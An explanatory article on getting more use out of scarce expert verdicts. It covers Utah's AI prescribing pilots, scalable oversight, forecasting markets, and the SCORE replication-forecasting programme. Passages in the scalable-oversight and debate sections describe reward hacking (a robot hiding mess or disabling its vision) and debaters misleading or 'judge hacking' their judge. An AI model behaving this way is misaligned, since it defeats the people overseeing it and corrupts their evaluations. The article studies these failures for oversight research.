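# Stretching scarce expert judgement with forecasts, amplification and debate

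## Why expert judgement is scarce and how it can be stretched

Expert judgement is the considered opinion of someone trained to settle a question that other people cannot reliably settle themselves, such as whether a skin condition needs a particular drug or whether a long argument contains a mistake. It takes time to produce, and experts usually have too few hours to answer every question that calls for it. Researchers in economics, forecasting and artificial intelligence (AI) have therefore proposed schemes for getting more use out of a small number of expert verdicts, meaning the judgements chosen experts reach after examining a question with proper time and care. In these schemes, a cheaper substitute, often an AI model or a crowd of forecasters, handles most cases, and the experts spend their time keeping it accurate.

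### The Utah acne pilot

In October 2026 the US state of Utah allowed Nolla Derm, an AI app from the company Nolla Health, to begin writing first-time prescriptions for acne. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and within about 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription. The pilot covers only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and severe or complex cases go to a human doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The state's agreement with the company runs for twelve months and expressly withholds any state endorsement (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

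Physicians review less as the pilot proceeds. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two licensed physicians must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. For patients 101 to 500, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month and every case that involved an escalation or a side effect. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

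Suppose that in the last stage the app writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month, and the physician reads 100 of them, drawn at random, and objects to five. The best estimate of the error rate is then 5%, and the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%. With 100 reviews, the state can distinguish a tolerable system from a bad one. The precision depends mainly on how many cases the physician reads and very little on how many the app handles, so as the volume grows, the physician can read a smaller share of the cases and get about the same precision.

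Checking 100 cases does not directly help the other 900 patients. At an error rate of 5%, a physician would have objected to about 45 of their prescriptions, and the sample does not show which ones. The review of side effects will find some of them, but only after something has gone visibly wrong. Small samples are also weak evidence about rare harms. If 500 patients are treated without a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about one patient in 170. The agreement target is similarly loose, because a system that agreed with physicians 93% of the time in the long run would still have nearly a 30% chance of scoring 95% or better on 100 cases.

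Utah lawmakers have since proposed a similar distinction. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation, posted on 24 November 2026, under which "meaningful review" requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it. By that definition, the acne pilot provides meaningful review of prescriptions for the first 100 patients. Later patients do not get it, even if their files are in the monthly sample, because the physician reads those files after the prescriptions have gone out.

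### Scalable oversight

AI researchers ran into the same shortage while training their systems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for each result, which someone or something has to supply. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named this difficulty *scalable oversight* and illustrated it with an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot's reward would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designers rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

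Scoring a system with simple, easily collected signals can lead to *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. A robot rewarded for an absence of visible mess can disable its own vision, or cover the mess with something opaque. A careful inspection would expose the trick, but designers can't inspect carefully very often. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining rare use of the true evaluation with frequent use of an easily measured proxy, and having the system learn when the proxy can be trusted. The simplest experiment they proposed is to reveal the reward on a random 10% of episodes, the same proportion as in Utah, and see whether the system learns nearly as well as if it had seen the reward on all of them. The sampled verdicts then measure the error rate and also change how the system behaves in the cases nobody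 inspects.

The meaning of the term has changed since then. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used it for the supervision of stronger AI systems by weaker ones. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the problem to both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. A definition that covers all these uses is the supervision of work that is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check directly.

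Having too many cases to judge and having cases that are too hard to judge are separate problems, and a remedy for one may do little for the other. A dermatologist can judge any single acne case but lacks the time to judge all of them, whereas an overseer who cannot follow a proof gains nothing from a lighter caseload. Practice also lags well behind the proposals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production, and its authors knew of no literature on stretching *human* oversight over large volumes of AI output.

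### Predicting, splitting and opposing

One way to improve on sampling is to have forecasters predict the expert's verdict on every case. An organiser can send a random share of the cases to the expert and pay the forecasters for their accuracy on those alone. Because the forecasters don't know beforehand which cases the expert will see, they have reason to forecast all of them carefully, and the cases the expert never examines still get a forecast. A machine can also do the forecasting. Amodei and colleagues proposed training a model on the available rewards to estimate the missing ones.

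The payment formula matters more than one might expect. Say a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that the expert will approve, and the organiser pays as many cents as the percentage the forecaster gave to whatever verdict the expert reaches. An honest report of 70% earns 58 cents on average, while a false claim of certainty earns 70, so this formula rewards exaggeration. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting their true belief. The best-known example deducts a squared error from a fixed fee. If the forecaster reports probability p, the deduction is (1 − p)² when the expert says yes and p² when the expert says no. For someone whose real belief is q, the expected deduction works out as

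q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term and can bring the second to zero only by reporting p = q. In the example, the average penalty is now 0.21 for reporting honestly and 0.30 for pretending to be certain.

A *prediction market* gets its forecasts from trading. Participants buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if the expert says yes and nothing otherwise. When the contract trades at 70 cents, the price is a forecast of roughly 70%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 80% expects to gain ten cents on each contract, and their buying pushes the price up. The market thus combines many judgements into one, which is called *aggregation*, and gives more weight to people who will stake more money. It needs enough traders with something to contribute, or a pricing formula that always offers them a trade.

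Forecasting helps most when a competent expert could settle each case given the time. When the question itself is too hard, it can be split up. A doctor who doubts a treatment plan might have one helper check whether the photographs really show acne and another look for conflicts with the patient's other medicines, then decide from their reports. *Amplification* means letting a person answer harder questions by delegating parts of them to helpers, usually AI models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) places it among the methods that break a hard evaluation into simpler pieces that people can supervise and recombine. The process is slow, since one question may generate dozens of smaller ones, so its designers add *distillation*, in which they train a model to give the assisted process's answers directly. The trained model can then act as a faster helper in the next round.

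A question may not divide cleanly into smaller ones, and a wrong answer to one of these can pass unnoticed into the final answer. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar problem in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a top-level agent gives tasks to sub-agents and rewards them for completing those tasks. The sub-agents may take actions that do not serve the top-level agent's real goal, just as the top-level agent may not serve the human's.

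Another approach is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a *judge*, either a person or a weaker model, decides who is right. The theory is that an error is easier to spot when someone has a motive to point it out. Bowman and colleagues observe that the method deliberately puts a model under pressure to mislead, because the side with the wrong answer has to find the most compelling case for it. Debate's advocates are betting that the other side can expose the flaw in terms the judge can follow. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. If judges decide no better after a debate than after a consultation, the opponent has added nothing. A debater can also win by *judge hacking*, a form of reward hacking that exploits the judge's systematic errors, such as a weakness for confident prose.

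### Sandwiching

A scheme meant for questions that people cannot check is hard to test, because nobody can tell whether it worked. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called *sandwiching*. The experimenter picks a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model using the oversight technique being tested, without any help from experts, including books the experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied with the result, they stop and the experts grade it. The non-experts are in the position that everyone may be in with more capable systems, except that here experts can find the mistakes.

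Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran an early, simplified version in 2022. Their participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help and another 100 without it. One group worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. The other worked on QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long, and had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants oversaw the chatbot only by talking with it, and answer keys took the place of the experts.

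| Percentage of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, but not as well as the experts. In their notes, several participants said they came to trust the model on facts and distrust it on long chains of reasoning. Some asked it about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation in between, which was an improvised way of splitting up the problem and cross-examining the model.

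However, the evidence is thin. Each task had five participants, and the researchers dropped one from each group for doing too well unaided, because the design requires people who perform worse than the model. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which would not be possible in real oversight. Most worryingly, access to the model took participants on MMLU from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time. The experimental design has aged better than the scores, which came from a 52-billion-parameter chatbot far weaker than its successors.

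### Matching the expert and being right

Sandwiching in its original form compares the non-experts' result with what experts would have achieved, whereas Bowman and colleagues compared it with an answer key. An earlier pilot in Utah shows how much the results of these two tests can differ. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that since January 2026 an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled renewals of medicines that a licensed provider had already prescribed. ICT Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that in the first five months physicians agreed with the AI's renewal decisions in 91% of cases, and in 97% after a second physician's review. The higher figure counts every case where at least one of two physicians agreed, according to a summary on the website Human Progress.

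The AI's decisions were the same under both counts. The six-point difference comes from renewals that one physician rejected and another accepted, so the AI had no single expert verdict to match for those patients. Neither percentage measures whether the patients were better off. ICT Health also mentions that no serious incidents were reported, which is more direct evidence on that question, though weak after five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the sample was small and that the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own. The state has begun an independent review.

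A scheme for stretching expert judgement can reproduce the expert's verdict accurately even when that verdict is wrong, so whether it matches the expert and whether the expert is right are separate questions. Forecasters who earn money by predicting a doctor's decisions will predict the doctor's bad habits too, and would lose money by correcting them. Splitting and debate are meant to improve the verdict itself by giving the person better material to work with, but misleading material can make it worse. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) makes a related distinction between choosing a suitable target for an AI system and verifying that a method comes close to it. It also raises the question of what an overseer should do when a system trained in this way appears to misbehave, since the system may have gone wrong or may have seen something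 the overseer missed.

Some questions have an answer that does not depend on the expert. Another laboratory can repeat an experiment, and an exam question has an answer key. Nobody has an independent answer to how much money one piece of free software deserves compared with another, so the most a scheme can do is reproduce the verdict of a well-chosen expert.

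## Paying forecasters to predict one researcher's verdicts

Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting tools, proposed using predictions to reproduce a trusted person's verdicts. In *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, Gooen (2018) imagined a reviewer called Samantha, who scores research papers from 1 to 10 by a long, careful procedure. Many people trust her scores, but there are far more papers than she can read, so other people predict how she would score them. In the simplest version, they have a month to forecast her scores for 100 papers, and Samantha then reviews ten of them, drawn at random. After a few rounds, outsiders can see how accurate the forecasts are and how best to combine them. Because Samantha reviews so few papers, she can spend 40 hours on each one instead of four. Gooen called this *prediction-augmented evaluation* and expected that AI models could eventually take over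 the forecasting.

He also considered letting Samantha choose which papers to review, such as those with the most doubtful forecasts. This might use her time better, but forecasters could then neglect any paper they didn't expect her to pick. A random draw avoids this problem. Deep Funding, a later scheme for dividing grants among open-source projects, also relies on spot checks.

### Ten claims from a history book

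Gooen helped organise a trial of the idea in 2019. The evaluator was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for "epistemic spot checks", in which she tests how far to trust a book by investigating some of its claims. She had already been trying out prediction markets on these checks (*Forecasting Epistemic Spot Checks*, 2019). The organisers chose her for her reputation and because forecasters could study her earlier evaluations. They published their results in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* and their reasoning in a companion post, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*. The word "amplifying" comes from iterated amplification, the AI training proposal that inspired the project, although nobody in the trial split the claims into smaller questions.

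Van Nostrand picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe, and added a question about the reliability of the whole book. One claim was that Britain's legal climate before the Industrial Revolution suited industry better than continental Europe's. She rated each claim's importance and spent three minutes on a first estimate, or *prior*. She gave most of her estimates as distributions showing where she expected her confidence to settle after ten more hours of work, because someone who thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true after three minutes may still expect research to move that figure a long way.

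Nineteen forecasters then predicted the distribution she would give after about 45 minutes of research, and explained their reasoning in comments. They did not know which claims she would examine. The organisers had recruited them through a mailing list, mostly from forecasting platforms and events connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Each received a fixed sum plus a bonus for predicting her verdicts better than the group's combined forecast did.

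Van Nostrand drew eight of the ten claims with a random number generator and spent six hours in total researching them. The forecasters had already collected useful sources, but their opinions might have swayed her, so the organisers gave her their comments with the opinions edited out. For example, she saw one forecaster's points about how the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution strengthened merchants, but not his or her view that the claim about Britain's legal climate was more likely true than not. After reaching her own conclusions, she read the full comments and forecasts and changed none of her answers.

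The organisers also checked whether her verdicts were stable. She researched two of the eight claims for another three hours each, and a week later she reread her notes on the other six and answered again. The organisers judged her highly consistent.

### Why rare audits can preserve the incentive

Examining eight claims out of ten saves an expert very little time. The scheme becomes useful only when she can examine a much smaller share, and forecasters will then keep working hard only if the payments rise to compensate. Let S be what a forecaster would earn on a claim if the expert were certain to examine it, and let q now stand for the probability that she does. If the organiser pays S/q on audited claims and nothing on the rest, the expected payment is

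q × (S/q) + (1 − q) × 0 = S

The adjustment also preserves the reward for effort. If an hour's work would raise S by three dollars, it raises the expected payment by three dollars whatever q is. The most profitable report stays the same too, because multiplying a proper scoring rule by a constant does not move its maximum. Without the adjustment, at an audit rate of 2%, the same hour would add only six cents to the expected payment. The organisers therefore noted that rewards would have to grow proportionally as they added claims beyond those Van Nostrand could evaluate.

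The payment becomes much less predictable, however. For a given S, its variance is

q × (S/q)² − S² = S² × (1 − q)/q

which grows without limit as q shrinks. For a forecast worth two dollars, the figures are:

| Share of claims audited | Payment if audited | Expected payment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.00 | $2 | $0 |
| 80% | $2.50 | $2 | $1 |
| 10% | $20.00 | $2 | $6 |
| 2% | $100.00 | $2 | $14 |

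The last row corresponds to 1,000 claims with 20 audits. At 45 minutes per audit, the expert works 15 hours instead of 750. The forecasters' pay does not fall, since someone who covers every claim still expects $2,000. The scheme moves the bottleneck from the researcher's time to prize money and competent forecasters, as acknowledged in the companion post.

A forecaster's risk depends on how many claims they cover. Suppose the value of their forecasts varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of one dollar. Someone who forecasts all 1,000 claims will have exactly 20 audited, and the standard deviation of their total pay is about $220. Someone who forecasts only 20 claims has about a two-in-three chance of earning nothing, because none of those claims will be audited. People who dislike risk will want higher pay or turn the work down.

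Risk aversion can also distort the forecasts. Under a squared-error rule, a report closer to 50% narrows the gap between the payments for being right and wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the expert will agree with a claim, and earns two dollars minus twice the squared error. Suppose also that they would only barely refuse an even bet to win $100 or lose $50, and are equally cautious however much money they have. If the expert audits every claim, the forecaster's best report is 69.8%, almost the same as their true belief. If the expert audits only 2% of claims and the payments are 50 times as large, their best report is about 64%.

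In an open contest, an organiser who pays for good forecasts but cannot collect money for bad ones may also reward gambles, or pay people just for signing up. When readers of the companion post raised this, the organisers replied that they had been able to choose their participants and trusted them to act in good faith. Their trial had an audit rate of 80%, so it did not show whether forecasters would stay diligent if the expert examined only one claim in 50.

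### What the forecasters achieved

The organisers averaged the final forecasts on each claim and scored the average with a logarithmic rule, which takes the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero. The recruited forecasters' average scored about −0.5, equivalent to giving a 70% chance to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's priors scored about −4, equivalent to giving that event a 5% chance. These equivalents are rough because the forecasts were full probability distributions, not single probabilities.

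The forecasters therefore predicted her conclusions much better than her own first guesses had. But the size of the gap is a poor guide to how much history they knew, because the logarithmic rule heavily penalises misplaced confidence. A narrow curve centred slightly off the right answer can score far worse than a wide one. The organisers suspected that much of the gain came from averaging several forecasts, which widened the curve. They also found that mixing in a flat distribution, which takes no research, would have improved the predictions.

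The method also cost more than asking Van Nostrand directly. The organisers surveyed the participants about the value of their time and estimated that a combined forecast from all 19 cost 20% more, not counting the organisers' own hours. Per unit of cost, the forecasters provided 72% as much information as she did. Together, these figures imply that the forecasters improved on her priors by about 86% as much as her research did.

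Most of that improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. If costs were proportional to the number of forecasters, two would have cost about an eighth as much as asking her. But two forecasters picked at random might have done worse, because the person who forecast first on most of the claims was one of the best. Later forecasters could see the running average and may have stayed close to it, in which case the results understate how much they could have contributed.

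### Reasons for caution

The result is based on one evaluator and eight resolved claims, and the organisers called the project an exploration rather than an experiment. They had run two earlier, smaller trials with roughly a tenth of the forecasting effort, in which the combined forecasts predicted the evaluations poorly. The extra effort may explain the difference, but with so few claims it could also be luck.

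After the main trial, the organisers added a comparison group of online crowdworkers, who also scored about −4. Judged on the average of Van Nostrand's final distribution, the crowdworkers did worse than her priors, so paying them had a negative return. They earned about $15 an hour, put in less effort and did not know whose verdicts they were predicting, so the comparison cannot show whether the recruited group did better because of forecasting skill, extra work or knowledge of Van Nostrand. The two groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped for most of the forecasting period.

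Van Nostrand's access to the forecasters' sources is a more serious problem for the measurement. A forecaster who finds only facts that support a claim may predict that she will accept it and, by sharing them, make her more likely to do so. Removing opinions from the comments does not solve this, because forecasters still choose which facts to include. Hiding the sources would have made the test cleaner, but Van Nostrand estimated informally that they saved her up to an hour on a claim. The organisers suggested repeating the test on questions with known answers and withholding the comments.

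Another reader pointed out that Van Nostrand and the recruited forecasters might share biases, such as a readiness to reject conventional wisdom, so they could agree with each other and still be wrong. As one remedy, the organisers considered asking forecasters for their own opinion as well as their prediction of hers. A forecaster who predicts her verdicts accurately but disagrees with them may know something she doesn't, or may just have a bias of their own.

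Forecasters can also be accurate on average and still miss the cases that matter most. The companion post gives the example of a venture capitalist whose forecasters always predict that she will not invest. They are right 99 times out of 100, but the one company they miss would have earned more than everything else in the portfolio.

One commenter proposed that a researcher with 100 questions instead hire ten assistants, give them ten questions each and pay them for the quality of their work. The commenter argued that evaluating research is usually easier than doing it, and that an employer can reward an assistant for explaining something clearly or warning her about her own bias. The organisers favoured forecasting because software can score and combine 100 numerical predictions at once, whereas someone would have to read 20 written reports. That advantage grows with the number of questions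 and is hard to see in a trial with only ten.

### What AI forecasters change

The cost was high in 2019 because of the human forecasters' time, most of which AI can now replace. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch for the chance that the US rate of common colds would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8 and gave 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster with an excellent record gave 5–10%. Alexander estimated that a human team would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take several weeks.

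If an expert like Van Nostrand costs $50 an hour, her 45 minutes on a claim would cost $37.50, compared with $45 for a forecast from the 2019 group and $8 for an AI forecast at FutureSearch's price. The AI forecast would be better value than her research if it supplied more than about a fifth as much information. For 1,000 claims, AI forecasts would cost $8,000 and 20 audits another $750, whereas having her examine every claim would cost $37,500. An organiser who runs the model directly also doesn't need to pay it for accuracy, so risk aversion no longer matters and the audits serve mainly to measure and correct the model's errors.

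AI forecasts have also become much more accurate. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model on the institute's test, ForecastBench, had an average squared error of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

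The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids that weakness by giving AI systems and professional forecasters the same questions in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed ten professionals by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. On this logarithmic scale, the 2025 gap means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The summer 2026 gap corresponds to about 0.3%, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Adding more bots made the forecasts worse, and a team of all 274 trailed by 12.08 points.

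These tests mostly concern public events and statistics, which are different from a researcher's verdict on a book. On many ForecastBench questions, the forecasters are given a prediction market's current price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters scored worse than that price and none clearly beat it. A system can do fairly well on such questions by staying close to the market price, but there is usually no market price to copy for an expert's future verdict.

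AI forecasts also have a bias that audits could help correct. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that language models hedge, for instance answering 60% when 85% would be justified. A statistical adjustment that pushes forecasts away from 50% corrects much of this, but fitting one to a single expert requires examples of her verdicts, and 20 audits provide very few. Forecasts also varied between runs, so the system combined several runs, which raises the cost.

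An AI forecaster might start with an advantage over the 2019 crowdworkers because it could read everything Van Nostrand had published before predicting her verdicts, but how well this would work is uncertain. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers still need to learn how its accuracy declines on other kinds. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, whose first round opens in December 2026, will test AI systems on the results of unpublished social science trials. This task is closer to forecasting research conclusions, but the scores will depend on measured effects, not on anyone's judgement of them.

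## Forecasting which of 3,000 published findings would replicate

In 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began funding a much larger test of whether forecasts can stand in for costly checks. Its programme, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), covered published findings in the social and behavioural sciences. The most direct way to check a finding is *replication*, in which other researchers test the same claim with new data. Replicating every finding would be too expensive, so DARPA also funded cheaper ways of predicting which findings would hold up.

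The programme's results appeared in April 2026. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), its 865 researchers drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They completed replications for only 164 papers, and 49% succeeded by the usual criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. Two teams of forecasters assessed 3,000 papers, Replication Markets using surveys and trading and repliCATS using structured group discussion.

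### Trading on claims that may never be tested

*Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) describes the design of Replication Markets, which worked through about 300 claims a month. In the first week of each round, participants answered surveys in batches of ten claims, giving the probability that each would replicate. To pay participants long before any replication results were due, the organisers used *surrogate scoring*, which grades each person against a stand-in for the truth, built from everybody's answers, and corrects for the stand-in's estimated error rate. The four best scorers on each batch shared $160. The method depends on participants collectively knowing something about the claims and answering independently. In the eighth round, the organisers discovered a coordinated attack that accounted for about a third of the surveys, though they judged the damage to be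 smaller than they had feared.

For the next two weeks, participants traded. A Yes share earned one point if researchers replicated the claim successfully, and a No share earned one point if they tried and failed. Neither earned anything if nobody tried, and traders did not know which claims would be tested. The organisers expected about ten replications per round and set aside $900 in prizes for each replication, to be divided among traders in proportion to the points they earned. Together with the survey prizes, the planned prizes came to about $46 per claim. One participant, who finished first in six of the ten rounds, later reported spending about two and a half minutes on each paper.

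Opening prices depended on the original study's *p-value*, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Claims with a p-value of 0.001 or less opened at 0.80, those above 0.001 and up to 0.01 opened at 0.40, and the rest opened at 0.30.

To keep trading possible on all 300 claims at once, Replication Markets used an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, with a formula called the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. If y and n are the numbers of Yes and No shares outstanding, adjusted to give the right opening price, then the price of a Yes share is

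2^(y/100) ÷ (2^(y/100) + 2^(n/100))

and a purchase costs whatever it adds to the quantity

100 × log₂(2^(y/100) + 2^(n/100))

The number 100 determines how many points it takes to move a price. Suppose a claim opens at 0.40 and a trader thinks it has a 60% chance of replicating. Moving the price to 0.60 means raising the odds from 2:3 to 3:2, a factor of 2.25. Buying 100 Yes shares doubles the odds, so this takes 100 × log₂ 2.25, or 117 shares. They cost 100 × log₂(0.60/0.40), or 58.5 points. The shares pay 117 points if the claim replicates, for a gain of 58.5, and nothing if the replication fails. By the trader's own estimate, the expected gain is 11.7 points if a replication is carried out.

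A trader gains or loses 100 times the change in the price's base-2 logarithmic score. The market thus applies a proper scoring rule to each trader's improvement on the previous forecast.

In the actual project, each participant had 300 points per round, enough for about five trades like this one, and unspent points expired. The best strategy was therefore to trade on the most badly mispriced claims and leave smaller errors alone. Traders also had a reason to favour claims whose replications looked easy to run, because selection depended partly on cost and on finding willing researchers. Tyner and colleagues, who ran the replications, report in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) that psychology made up 24% of the papers sampled and 35% of those replicated.

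### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

The repliCATS team used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) describes. Each member of a group reads the paper and privately gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for the probability that the claim will replicate, along with reasons. The members then see and discuss one another's estimates and reasons. Finally, each member privately gives a second set of estimates, and software combines the group's estimates into a single forecast.

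The first estimates are private, so the first person to speak cannot anchor everyone else's. In the discussion, someone who has spotted a flaw in the statistics can tell the others, whereas a trader who spots the same flaw can only move the price. The final step can combine the estimates in many ways, and the team's published dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, includes forecasts from 38 of them.

### How much 37 replications can show

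Mody and colleagues compared both teams' forecasts with 37 high-powered replications in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (2026). That is about 1% of the papers forecast. Because each team had several versions of its forecasts, the results come as medians and ranges:

| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, median | 0.76 | 0.76 |
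| AUC, range | 0.72–0.82 | 0.68–0.81 |
| Correct predictions, median | 73% | 68% |
| Correct predictions, range | 68–76% | 59–78% |

AUC stands for "area under the curve". If we accept every finding with a forecast above some cutoff, lowering the cutoff admits a larger share of the findings that replicate and of those that don't. The curve plots one share against the other. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen finding that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen finding that failed. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If 18 of the 37 findings replicated and 19 failed, there would be 342 pairs of one replicated and one failed finding, and an AUC of 0.76 would mean that the forecasts ranked about 260 of them correctly. AUC depends only on the ranking, so being too optimistic about every finding by the same amount doesn't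 lower it.

With so few replications, these figures are imprecise. The best repliCATS version was right 78% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 91%. Even the 78% is generous, because nobody could have known beforehand which version would do best. The two teams' median accuracies differ by about two findings out of 37. An AUC of 0.76 has an interval of about 0.60 to 0.92, assuming the same split of successes and failures. The forecasts were probably better than chance, but there are too few data to tell whether trading or discussion worked better.

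### Prices, averages and a simple rule

Gordon pooled four earlier projects in which researchers had forecast the outcomes of 103 replications through both markets and surveys. Market prices fell on the correct side of 50% for 75 findings and average survey answers for 68, a difference that could easily be chance. The prices also had a lower average error, 0.384 compared with 0.423 for the surveys, and that difference was statistically significant. The markets were more reliable at predicting failure than success. Only three of the 31 findings priced below 50% replicated, whereas about a third of those priced above 50% failed to replicate.

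Much of what the forecasters knew was available from the p-value in the original paper. Gordon also reports that about 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the others. These rates imply that someone who predicted success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right about 75 of the 103 findings, the same number as the market, with much less effort. The market prices did contain extra information, since their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the two p-value groups.

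Comparisons of markets with surveys usually mix up the quality of people's opinions with the way the organisers combine them. The Good Judgment Project, a team in a US government forecasting tournament, separated the two by having 535 market participants state a probability before each order, so that the same people, with the same information, produced both prices and opinions. On 113 questions about world events, the prices had an average squared error of 0.114, compared with 0.142 for a plain average of the opinions. The researchers then kept only the most recent fifth of the opinions, gave more weight to people with good track records and pushed the result away from 50%. This reduced the error to 0.105, slightly below the market's, although the difference was not statistically significant. Averaging the prices with these combined opinions gave significantly better forecasts than the prices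 alone.

A well-built average of forecasts can therefore match a market, but building one requires the forecasters' track records. SCORE's forecasters had no track records from the programme itself, because the replication results came after the forecasting. Replication Markets instead used surrogate scores to identify its best forecasters.

Forecasters also tend to expect too many successes. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), the market predicted a 70% success rate and the survey 65%, but the actual rate was 57%. This matters less if the forecasts are only used to choose which studies to spend replication money on. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on 41 studies, then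 replicated the 12 with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. The researchers also replicated two of the remaining studies, chosen at random, and scaled up the payments on those to give traders a reason to consider the middle of the list too.

### Where the human forecasts were weaker

The 2025 study of COVID-19 preprints applied the repliCATS procedure to 100 claims from papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. Beginners classified 69% of the claims correctly and more experienced participants 61%. The researchers had expected the opposite, although the two groups' average accuracy did not differ significantly. Of the 29 claims with adequate replications, 19 replicated successfully, so always predicting success would have been correct 66% of the time. Neither group's forecasts had a statistically significant correlation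 with the outcomes.

The same paper reviews an earlier project in which forecasts from surveys and markets were right only half the time. The project's 22 tests checked whether established theories held in a new setting, rather than closely replicating earlier studies. People who can recognise a weak study may be much less able to predict where else a sound result will hold.

### Machines that forecast replications

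Software could score thousands of papers at little cost, and three SCORE teams tried to build it. Their methods included simulated markets, models based on features of the papers and programs that analysed the structure of the arguments. Rajtmajer and colleagues report in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (2026) that the systems matched the distribution of human judgements modestly well but failed to separate replicable claims from non-replicable ones. The teams had designed the systems to predict experts' assessments, which were themselves only forecasts of the replications, so a system could learn to match the experts without learning what makes a finding replicate.

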